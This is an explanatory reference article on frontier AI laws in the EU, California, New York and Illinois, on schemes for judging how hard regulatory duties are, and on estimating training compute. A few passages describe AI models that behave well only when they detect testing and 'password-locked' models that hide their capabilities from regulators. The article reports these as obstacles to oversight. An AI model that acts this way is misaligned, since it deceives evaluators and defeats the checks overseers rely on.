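# How hard AI regulatory duties are to carry out, and how far developers comply

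## What do AI laws require of developers, and what counts as complying?

AI regulatory duties are what a law requires a company to do because it trains or releases an AI model, such as publishing a safety document or telling a public authority about an accident. For years the companies that train the most capable models (developers, or "providers" in EU law) decided for themselves what to test and disclose. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law. Four laws matter most in Europe and the United States. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose models. California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois'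 SB 315 followed.

### Which models and companies the laws cover

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text and code or answering questions about an image. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The American statutes use the equivalent term "foundation model", which they define as a model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. People in the field use "frontier model" loosely for whatever is most capable at the moment, but the three states define it as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

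That total is the model's training compute. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as multiplications. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law's duties apply. The American figure is 10^26 FLOP, or a one followed by 26 zeros. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold a tenth as high, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Its developer then owes heavier duties. Lighter duties start well below that, because European Commission guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose from roughly 10^23 FLOP if it can generate language, or images or video from text.

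Nobody can measure a model's dangerous abilities before the model exists, though lawmakers would presumably prefer to regulate those abilities directly. Developers do plan and pay for compute in advance, and larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. Large runs are also expensive, so a high compute threshold leaves small firms alone. California's legislature gave this as a purpose, writing in its findings that the state should track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an archived copy of the enacted text).

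Compute is a proxy for what lawmakers care about, and it may be becoming a less accurate one. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, and from letting a model use more computing power when it answers. The state laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further rounds of training on particular tasks or by reward) toward the compute total, but not the computing power that a finished model uses to answer. California's legislators also conceded in their findings that smaller models might later pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

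SB 53 therefore requires the California Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how complicated that judgement is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It took public comments until 1 June 2026. The legislature would have to adopt any change.

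The states add a second threshold, based on revenue. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report serious incidents and publish a basic transparency report, which is released with the model and describes its uses and limits. It need not publish a safety framework, which explains how a developer assesses and limits severe risks. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI have no comparable revenue threshold.

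### The duties, and when they start

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required yearly independent audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the later bill as a pared-down successor without either provision, and a California State Assembly analysis called SB 53's approach "very light-touch". SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes.

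New York's law changed more. The RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The replacement text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), omits that prohibition and follows California's law closely, often word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

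Illinois then brought the audits back with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to make developers hire an independent auditor. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later. In the version the state senate passed, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the table below follows, the duty to have a safety framework also starts in 2028.

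| | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models; heavier duties above 10^25 FLOP | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | As California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As California |
| From when | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
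| Report compute | Yes: notice on reaching 10^25 FLOP, and a figure in the technical documentation | No | No | No |
| File and publish | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content | Transparency report; confidential summaries of risk from internal use | As California, plus a statement of owners and contacts | As New York |
| Follow a safety framework | Must assess and reduce systemic risk; the Code of Practice adds a written framework | Yes, if large | Yes, if large | Yes, if large |
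| Test | Yes, above 10^25 FLOP | Through the developer's own framework | Through the developer's own framework | Through the developer's own framework |
| Report incidents | Yes, above 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Submit to yearly audit | No | No | No | Yes, if large |

As of December 2026, only the European and Californian duties have been in force long enough to leave a record of compliance, and the European record is partial. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models before August 2026, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. New York's and Illinois' laws have been enacted but are not yet in force.

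The three states use compute to decide which developers are covered, but none of their statutes expressly requires a developer to report how much it used. New York and Illinois will require large developers to file a statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. Both statutes list names, addresses, owners and contact people as items for the statement, and each state's agency may ask for more. Developers work out for themselves whether they have exceeded the compute threshold, and the calculation can be complicated.

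Testing is similar. The EU's act directly requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses dangerous capabilities, and to comply with that framework. The law doesn't prescribe particular tests, so testing is compulsory only to the extent that the framework commits the developer to it. The developer must also summarise the resulting assessments when it releases a model.

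The state laws are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as one regulatory template, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the frameworks that California and New York require identical. The two frameworks cover the same topics, but California's must describe how the developer "approaches" each one, while New York's must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. A New York regulator could read that wording as requiring more. Developers must also report incidents within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, but within 15 days in California.

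### Legal duties, voluntary pledges and the EU Code of Practice

Most of what these laws require began as voluntary public pledges by companies. A company chooses the wording of its pledge and can drop it later, and no authority can fine it merely for doing so. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. California's legislature acknowledged this practice in its findings but judged it inadequate because not all developers provided "consistent and sufficient" reporting. New York's legislature adopted nearly the same sentence.

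SB 53 makes a developer's pledge legally binding but leaves most of the drafting to the developer. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and the attorney general can seek a civil penalty if the company departs from it. The framework must address ten topics, including how the developer secures unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and manages risk from using a model inside the company. The statute does not set how strict these measures must be. A developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

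The EU instead used a code to put broad legal language into practice. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models are short and general, so independent experts drafted a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show providers what would satisfy those duties. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. A provider that signs and follows the code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until formal European standards exist. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still meet the same duties and show the Commission another adequate means of doing so.

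OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Meta broke no law by declining, and signing does not prove that a company does what the code describes. Headlines about who has "signed up to the AI Act" encourage people to assume otherwise.

American law has similar but more limited mechanisms. A developer can meet the requirement to publish a transparency report by putting the required information in a system card, the long technical document that many companies already issue with a model. California may also designate a federal incident-reporting rule as equivalent to its own. A developer could then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead, and failing to meet that rule would violate the state law.

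### Compliance, inability, contested compliance and evasion

A required document or test can be missing for reasons other than cheating, though people tend to assume that the company cheated. An invented developer, Northgate, can illustrate these reasons. It has $2 billion in yearly revenue, trains frontier models and operates in California.

In the simple case, the developer complies. Northgate promises in its framework to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Its staff run the test before release, apply the safeguards the framework prescribes for the result, and summarise the assessment in the system card on release day.

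Inability means that a developer tries to perform a duty but cannot, because no adequate method exists or the developer lacks the information. Suppose Northgate has also promised to establish whether its model would deceive the company's monitoring. The model can tell tests from real use and behaves well in the tests, so staff cannot say how it would behave outside them. This difficulty is realistic, since Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use. Inability does not automatically excuse a developer. SB 53 has no express exception for a developer that finds its own promise impossible to keep, although Northgate could amend its framework.

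Contested compliance is a dispute over what a duty demands, whether the company met it, or whether the law is valid. Northgate gives a released model another round of reinforcement learning and ships the update without a new transparency report. SB 53 requires a report for a "substantially modified" model. The company maintains that this model is not substantially modified, and the attorney general disagrees. Both may be sincere, since the statute gives no numerical test and has each large developer describe in its framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists similar questions that California still has to settle, including which companies the rules should cover and how detailed a framework should be. A company can also dispute how much of SB 53 is in force, because the law does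 not apply where federal law preempts it.

A company evades a duty by arranging its affairs so that the duty does not apply, or by hiding its failure to meet it. Northgate's engineers calculate that a model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations, counting reinforcement learning. Executives breach the law by recording only the original run, 8 × 10^25, and treating the model as not covered. If they had stopped the whole project at 9.9 × 10^25 to stay under the threshold, they would have evaded the duty lawfully.

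These failures can be hard to tell apart from outside, since in several of them the public sees only that a document is missing. But they need different remedies. A larger fine won't help a developer that lacks a working test, and better science won't stop a developer from falsifying its records. SB 53 partly separates honest mistakes from deception. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

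### Why compliance does not show that risk fell

A company can satisfy all of this and still release a dangerous model. None of the three state laws sets a level of risk above which a developer may not release, and the one provision that came near it, in the original RAISE Act, did not survive the rewrite. Because each large developer writes its own framework, a company with modest commitments can comply more easily than one with demanding commitments. An ambitious developer that misses one of its own targets has broken the law, while a timid competitor with weaker safeguards has a clean record. (The EU's act is stronger here, since it requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, but somebody still has to judge how much mitigation is enough.)

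The harm is also rare by definition. The states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident of certain kinds, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Most years would probably pass without such an event even if the frameworks didn't work, so a good record doesn't show whether they do. Test results would be the natural substitute, but they have the same problem that Northgate's staff ran into.

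California's lawmakers wrote that they intended SB 53 to create more transparency, and that safety would depend in part on developers taking due care. Ziosi and her co-authors present the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as a starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. By that standard, compliance is valuable even where risk stays the same, because outsiders can check a published assessment and the attorney general can enforce a published commitment.

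## How can duties be sorted by how hard they are to carry out?

New York will require a large developer to name its owners, which a clerk can do in an afternoon. The EU requires the provider of a very large model to reduce systemic risk, and experts may not agree on how to do that. Most duties fall between these two in difficulty, and researchers have published several schemes that help to place them. The schemes cover government purchasing rules, proposals for regulation, a hypothetical licensing system, and public policy in general, but none sorts the duties in today's AI laws.

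### What experts already know how to check

Some duties are hard because nobody has a working method for carrying them out. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) examines how far experts could check an AI system against the rules that governments use when they buy one. It takes the technical criteria from two procurement checklists, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and the World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box*, and groups them under seven topics, including data checks, monitoring and privacy. Within each topic, it separates what experts can check now, what needs further technical innovation, and what needs help from other disciplines such as law and social science.

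Canada's directive, for example, tells departments to test the data behind an automated decision for unintended bias before launch. Analysts can already do part of this. They can find outliers and wrongly labelled examples, and they can measure whether a group is under-represented if the data record which group each person belongs to. Predicting how a flaw in the data will affect the finished system is harder. Shen and colleagues describe a set of traffic photographs for which analysts know how much the human labellers disagreed. Analysts have no good way to predict from this how a self-driving car trained on the photographs will behave.

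Part of the problem lies in how people use an algorithm rather than in the technology. If a hospital uses predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for illness, it may treat minority patients unfairly even when the predictions are unbiased, because people with poorer access to care spend less on it. An analyst who checked only the accuracy of the predictions would miss this.

A single sentence of the directive therefore falls into all three groups. The scheme is useful for showing which part of a duty a company can perform and where it will get stuck. It is weaker on non-technical obstacles. Shen and colleagues assume that enough qualified reviewers are available, and they say little about companies that want to mislead those reviewers, though they concede that an adversary could game a given set of monitoring measures. A vendor that wants a government contract has a reason to let the buyer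 inspect its system, which a developer under investigation may not have.

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, take a similar approach to proposed regulation in the United States. They call a proposal technically feasible if the engineering solutions it needs are available and experts agree on them. They describe several ways in which a proposal can fall short:

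- The technology may not exist. Experts disputed whether anyone could reliably watermark AI-written text, meaning insert a hidden signal that identifies it as machine-made.
- Experts may interpret the goal differently. Fairness has several mathematical definitions, and researchers have proved that a system cannot satisfy some of them at once.
- A method may work but damage something else that lawmakers want. Privacy rules can deprive a company of the demographic data it would need to look for discrimination.

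A duty to explain every prediction an AI system makes faces all of these difficulties. Existing methods work poorly on the most advanced systems, researchers disagree about which method is right, and some may make the system less accurate.

### What a government must be able to do

Guha and colleagues also ask whether a proposal is institutionally feasible, meaning whether the executive branch has the capacity to develop and implement the rules. They apply both standards to four common kinds of regulation. The definitions in this table come from their earlier policy brief, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023), and most of the difficulties it lists come from the longer article.

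| Kind of regulation | What a company must do | Technical difficulty | Institutional difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Share information about its system with the public | The information may be impossible to collect | The agency must know what to ask for and be able to verify the answers |
| Registration | Give the government information about its system | The criteria for registering may not track risk | Large volume, evasion, and coordination between agencies |
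| Licensing | Get approval before developing or deploying a system | Standards that suit every application are hard to define | Supervision and enforcement, which may need a dedicated agency |
| Auditing | Have auditors verify that its system meets the rules | Uniform criteria are hard to find | Auditors must stay independent of the companies they audit |

Current AI laws use three of these. California's transparency reports are disclosure, New York's statement of owners and contacts is close to registration, and Illinois will require audits. None of the three states requires a developer to get a licence before it trains or releases a frontier model.

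US federal agencies have struggled even with disclosure, which looks like the easiest duty because the company collects the information and the regulator only has to define what it wants. A 2020 presidential order required agencies to publish inventories of how they used AI, but Guha and colleagues report that at most half of those with demonstrable uses did so. Customs and Border Protection at first refused to classify its facial scanning as AI. An earlier attempt by about thirty Stanford students to compile such an inventory from outside government took more than a year, partly because officials had very different ideas of what AI was. In New York City, officials worried that a similar rule "would apply to every calculator and Excel document".

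These agencies, which weren't protecting profits or trade secrets from a competitor, still had trouble making a list because they first had to decide what belonged on it.

The main weakness of sorting duties by kind of regulation is that each kind is broad enough to include both easy and hard duties. Disclosure, for example, covers both a company's postal address and its forecast of the harm a model might cause, and Guha and colleagues themselves doubt that developers can make such forecasts reliably. They also deliberately leave political feasibility out of their analysis, although they acknowledge that real laws are often compromises with political constraints.

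### What companies could hide

A company that knows how to perform a duty may still decide not to. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) gives this possibility the most attention, and proposes a much stricter system than any of the laws described so far. A company would need a regulator's permission to start a very large training run. While the model trained, the two would agree on conditions for its release, and the company would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. The regulator would repeat a sample of the experiments before approving the model. Salvador borrowed most of this from how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft.

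He sorts the obstacles to his proposal into five kinds:

- Enforcement challenges are about making companies obey the rules.
- Demonstration challenges are about proving that a model is ready for release.
- Resource challenges are about the regulator's staff and workload.
- Competition challenges are about the burden on companies and on American AI.
- The fundamental challenge is that another theory of regulation might work better.

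He then grades the individual obstacles by depth. He calls a challenge shallow if he is fairly certain it will not be a significant barrier, deep if it needs much more work before the system could succeed, and blurry if nobody knows enough to say whether it is shallow or deep.

| Kind | Challenge | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Unsanctioned development | Shallow |
| Enforcement | Fraudulent experiments and results | Blurry |
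| Enforcement | Neglect of required safety and security measures | Blurry |
| Enforcement | Unsanctioned deployment, for example inside the company or by swapping models | Deep |
| Demonstration | Quantifying the scale and likelihood of a model's risks | Blurry |
| Demonstration | Listing all the conditions that would make a model ready for release | Deep |
| Demonstration | Showing that a model meets each condition | Deep |
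| Resource | Hiring enough talented staff | Blurry |
| Resource | Regulating an industry with many firms | Shallow |
| Resource | Compute thresholds that become outdated | Deep |
| Competition | Undue burdens on small or new firms | Shallow |
| Competition | Effect of regulatory costs and delays on America's lead in AI | Deep |
| Fundamental | Other theories of regulation may work better | Not graded |

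Unsanctioned development means training a model above the compute threshold without permission, mostly by under-reporting the compute a company plans to use. Salvador grades this as shallow because such a large project is hard to hide. Few data centres could handle it, and when he wrote, a presidential order required the owners of the largest computing clusters to report their location and capacity. Auditors could inspect the data centres. Cloud providers could also verify their customers' identities, as banks do, which would make it harder to split one training run between several orders.

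Salvador is less sure about fraudulent results. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road, and regulators found out only when an employee disobeyed instructions and told them. An AI developer could also falsify its tests, and experiments on a model may be harder to observe and understand than a drug trial or a test flight. However, a regulator could repeat some experiments without telling the company which ones, and could develop its own private tests. A few false results also might not matter much. Salvador can't tell how these considerations balance out, so he grades the problem as blurry.

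Unsanctioned deployment is a deep problem because the regulator may never see it. A company could get one model approved and then release a different one. Researchers have shown that a model can be "password-locked" to imitate a less capable model until someone enters a password. The regulator might therefore test the right model and still not see what it can do. Engineers could also copy a model when its supervised training ends and use it inside the company. Salvador discusses several defences, including hardware that helps verify how a model was trained and legal protection for whistleblowers, but doesn't think they solve the problem yet.

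He thinks most companies would usually follow the rules. Newer models quickly overtake older ones, so a company always needs its next approval. A regulator that has caught it cheating might make that approval slower and more expensive.

Salvador grades the problems of one proposed approval system, so his grades don't apply directly to duties already in force. For example, he calls it a deep challenge to show that a model meets every condition for release, but SB 53 sets no such conditions. His points about concealment apply better. California receives confidential summaries of the risks from internal deployment, and a company that could hide a model from the regulator in the proposed system could presumably leave it out of those summaries too.

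### Where wording and interests clash

*Synthesizing the Implementation Literature* (Matland, 1995) proposes a political science model of how public policies in general are carried out. The model sorts policies by how ambiguous they are and how much conflict there is over them, which gives four combinations.

| | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Low ambiguity | Administrative implementation: officials follow explicit instructions, and results are similar everywhere | Political implementation: the outcome depends on who has the power to get their way |
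| High ambiguity | Experimental implementation: results vary with the people involved | Symbolic implementation: the outcome depends on the strength of local coalitions |

A duty to name a contact person is administrative. A ban on training any model above 10^26 FLOP would be just as clear, but developers would fight it, so its implementation would be political. Testing whether a model deceives its users is closer to experimental, at least when the developer wants the answer as much as the regulator does. A duty to make hiring software fair might be symbolic, since employers and applicants could disagree about what fairness means and how much to spend on it.

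Matland's model gives weight to conflict, which Shen's and Guha's schemes mostly don't. It also shows that people can resist a duty they understand perfectly. Zahariadis and Exadaktylos (2016), quoted on the web page *Political Implementation*, call compliance "contested" in exactly this situation, where the goals are clear and the conflict is bitter. Northgate's dispute with the attorney general was instead contested because the wording was vague.

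The model's assumption that a clear policy is relatively easy to monitor fits AI less well. A rule that nobody may use a model before the regulator approves it is about as clear as a rule can be, but Salvador thinks a regulator might never see it violated. The model also treats uncertainty about a policy's methods as a form of ambiguity, which groups vague wording with missing scientific knowledge, though a legislature can fix only the wording by amending the law.

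### The four tests

Each scheme catches something that the others miss. Combining them gives four questions to ask about any duty:

1. Is the trigger clear? A company needs to know whether the duty applies to it, and when. Matland's idea of ambiguity covers part of this, and the federal AI inventories show how much trouble an unclear definition can cause.
2. Is there an accepted method? This comes from Shen's distinction between what experts can and can't check, and from Guha's account of technical feasibility.
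3. How strong is the incentive to avoid it? Matland's idea of conflict and Salvador's enforcement challenges both point to this.
4. Can outsiders check it? Guha's account of institutional feasibility raises this question, and Salvador's example of secret internal use shows why it has to be separate from whether the rule is clear.

These four tests are this reference's own synthesis. None of the sources proposes them, and nobody has checked them against data on which duties companies perform. The tests leave out some things that matter to lawmakers, such as whether a duty makes anyone safer, and they account for cost only indirectly, because an expensive duty gives a company more reason to avoid it.

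Adding the answers up into a score would be a mistake. A ban on secret internal use has a clear trigger and an easy method, which is not to use the model, but it could still fail completely if the incentive to break it is strong and nobody outside the company can see what happens inside. The fourth test can also have more than one answer for the same duty, since a regulator may have a legal right to see documents that the public can't.

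### Two examples: a representative and a human overseer

The EU's AI Act requires providers from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative before they put a general-purpose model on the EU market. The representative is a person or company in the EU that deals with regulators for the provider. When the duty applies is fairly clear, since a company normally knows where it is established and whether it offers its model in the EU. Whether it applies is more debatable for open-source models, which are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. The provider makes the appointment by signing a written mandate, a simple step that manufacturers of other products have long taken under EU law.

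Any company that wants to do business openly in Europe has little incentive to avoid the duty. A provider with no office there might prefer not to give regulators someone to contact, but it would risk a fine to avoid a modest expense. Outsiders can partly check compliance. The EU's AI Office can ask the representative for a copy of the mandate, though the article that creates the duty doesn't require the provider to publish the representative's name.

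This makes the appointment one of the easiest duties in the act, and a provider can sign the mandate in a day. The representative's own job is harder, because it must verify that the provider has met its other duties. For the largest models, these include assessing and reducing systemic risk, which AI researchers might struggle to verify. The representative must end the mandate if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules.

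Human oversight is difficult from the start. The AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, such as screening job applicants or assessing whether someone should get credit. This classification is unrelated to the compute thresholds for general-purpose models.

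It can be unclear which of the act's rules apply to a system. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) points out that this depends on the system's intended use. The act lists high-risk uses but excludes some systems with those uses if they don't pose a significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. A company that sells software for sorting job applications could dispute whether the software only sorts them or helps choose who gets hired.

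Only part of the oversight duty has an accepted method. Engineers know how to build a button that stops a system, and an inspector can test it. Under the act, overseers should also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the human tendency to trust machines too much. The act doesn't specify how often an overseer has to catch a mistake for the oversight to count as effective, and the right rate would probably differ between hiring and medicine. Shen and colleagues found the Canadian and World Economic Forum checklists fairly comprehensive, but thought they covered too little of how people would work with the system in practice.

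A hypothetical example shows why the incentive is a problem. An employer buys software to rank 2,000 job applications and asks one recruiter to review the results in an eight-hour day, which leaves about 14 seconds for each application. Spending five minutes on each would take more than four working weeks, and the employer bought the software to avoid that kind of work. Provider and employer both save money if the oversight is mostly a formality. Marino and Lane also cite a 2021 estimate, made before the act was final, that compliance could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost.

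Outsiders would have trouble telling the difference. An inspector could read the instructions, confirm that the recruiter has had training and count how often the recruiter overruled the software. But if the recruiter overruled it in only 1% of cases, the software might be very good, or the recruiter might be clicking "approve" without reading. To find out, the inspector would have to plant wrong rankings and see whether the recruiter noticed, or have independent experts review a sample of decisions.

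### Why the answers need a date

One objection to sorting duties by difficulty is that difficulty changes. A duty that is impossible this year may be routine in three years, or the reverse, so a permanent label of "easy" or "hard" will mislead people.

Technology can make duties harder or easier to check. Marino and Lane argue that AI systems now change so often that a human assessment may be out of date as soon as it is finished. They propose software that would check a system continuously and repair any violations it found. Their proposal is only a blueprint, and they acknowledge that an important part of it, verifying information from an outside supplier without direct access to the supplier's data, is still an open research problem. If researchers solve that problem, outsiders will be able to check duties that they can't check today.

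A trigger can also stay clear but stop picking out the right models. Salvador cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, and that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Over four years, the first trend would cut the cost of a given capability by a factor of 64 (2^6) and the second by a factor of 4 (2^2), for a combined factor of 256. A model that cost $150 million in 2024 would cost about $600,000 in 2028, which is close to the $1 million forecast Salvador reports. The developer could still calculate its compute as before, but a model with the same abilities might by then fall well below the threshold. These are extrapolations, and either trend could slow.

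Politics can change the answers faster. Salvador called unsanctioned development a shallow challenge partly because a presidential order required owners of large computing clusters to report them. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A Hoover Institution paper describes his administration's general course as rescinding safety requirements, preempting state regulation and resisting even voluntary oversight, although it notes that a later order included a voluntary framework for evaluating models. Salvador's grade may still be right, because large training runs still need rare and expensive data centres, but the reporting order no longer supports it.

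The objection is a good reason to put a date on each answer, but some of the four answers become outdated faster than others. The wording of a trigger usually stays the same until a legislature, regulator or court changes it, whereas the incentive to avoid a duty can change whenever a competitor releases a better model.

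## Is it easy to report how much computing power a model took to train?

Training compute is easy to report for most models. A developer knows how large its model is, how much data it used and how long its chips ran, and can estimate training compute from those figures with a few multiplications. This is harder when a model is close to a compute threshold, because whether the model exceeds it can then depend on which parts of the work the developer counts. Only the EU makes developers report the figure, but American developers also need it to know whether the state laws apply to them.

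### Two ways to estimate training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods, though a provider may use another if it is accurate enough. One method starts from the model. For a typical large language model, the formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

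Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the 10^26 that the three states use. EU law would presume that a model trained with this much computing power poses systemic risk, while California wouldn't treat it as a frontier model.

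The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, since they spend some of their time waiting for data or for each other. Suppose a developer runs 16,000 chips for 70 days (about 6.05 million seconds) at 40% utilisation. The Commission gives the peak speed of one common chip, Nvidia's H100, as 989 trillion operations per second. The total is then:

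16,000 × (6.05 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The two methods agree here because the example was chosen to make them match. In practice, an engineer can use one to check the other, and a large gap would suggest a mistake in one of the inputs. Utilisation is the input most likely to be wrong. At 50% utilisation instead of 40%, the same chips would have done 4.8 × 10^25 operations.

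The formula with the 6 assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token. Many newer models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token, so the developer has to multiply by the number of active parameters instead of the total. The hardware method works for any design, but the developer must exclude whatever else the chips were doing besides training. If the number of chips changed during training, the developer calculates the computing power used in each period and adds up the results.

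The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer can't reduce the total computing power it reports by using less precise arithmetic. Chips do low-precision calculations faster, which shortens training but doesn't reduce the number of operations.

### What counts toward the total

Suppose a small European company trains a model with 49 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. The formula gives 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 12% below the EU threshold. The company then improves the model with reinforcement learning, which adds 20% to the compute. The total is almost 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company must meet the heavier duties for models with systemic risk.

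As a general rule, the Commission says providers should include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. California's SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning and any "other material modifications", according to the definition reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database. That definition otherwise omits most of the details that the Commission covers.

| Use of compute | EU guidelines | SB 53's definition |
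|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Experiments that only teach the staff something | Need not count | Not mentioned |
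| Training a larger model whose outputs teach this one | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training the models whose weights a developer merges into this one | Counts | Not mentioned |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. Suppose the same company has its model generate 10 trillion tokens and keeps only the best 1 trillion. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the whole batch takes roughly 10^24 FLOP, and the part the company keeps accounts for about a tenth of that. The Commission wants the whole batch counted, because the company had to generate all of it to select the best part. The total would then be 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP before any reinforcement learning.

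The Commission also says that developers need not count the computing power used in a failed experiment in generating data if they discard the results. A developer that keeps even a tenth of a batch must therefore count the computing power used to generate all of it. The exemption is logical because discarded data can't improve a model, but two honest engineers could disagree about whether a partly abandoned project was one experiment or several.

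Reinforcement learning raises similar questions. The model writes many attempts at a problem, and training then favours the approaches that scored well. A second model, called a reward model, may score the attempts. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the reward model but doesn't mention the compute used to run it. The formula with the 6 also fits this work badly, because the model may generate many tokens that it never trains on. The developer would therefore probably do better to rely on its hardware records.

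Compute used to change a finished model also counts, under rules that depend on who makes the change. If the original provider does more training, the EU treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the old total. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, this would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original training compute uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk. The Commission expects few companies to reach either figure for now.

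California's SB 1047 would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to a California State Assembly analysis. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning.

### Error margin and deadline

The Commission accepts an estimate that the provider believes to be accurate within 30%. For Llama 3.1 405B, that range would run from about 2.7 × 10^25 to 4.9 × 10^25, all of it above the EU threshold and below California's. The margin matters only near a threshold. A model with an estimate of 8.8 × 10^24 could have a true total of 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold, but the Commission bases the duty to notify on the estimate. It tells providers whose estimates fall below the threshold to keep monitoring their use of compute.

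A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve chips long before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the computing power before they start. The notice may therefore be due before the model exists. It must state the computing power to two significant figures and describe how the provider estimated it.

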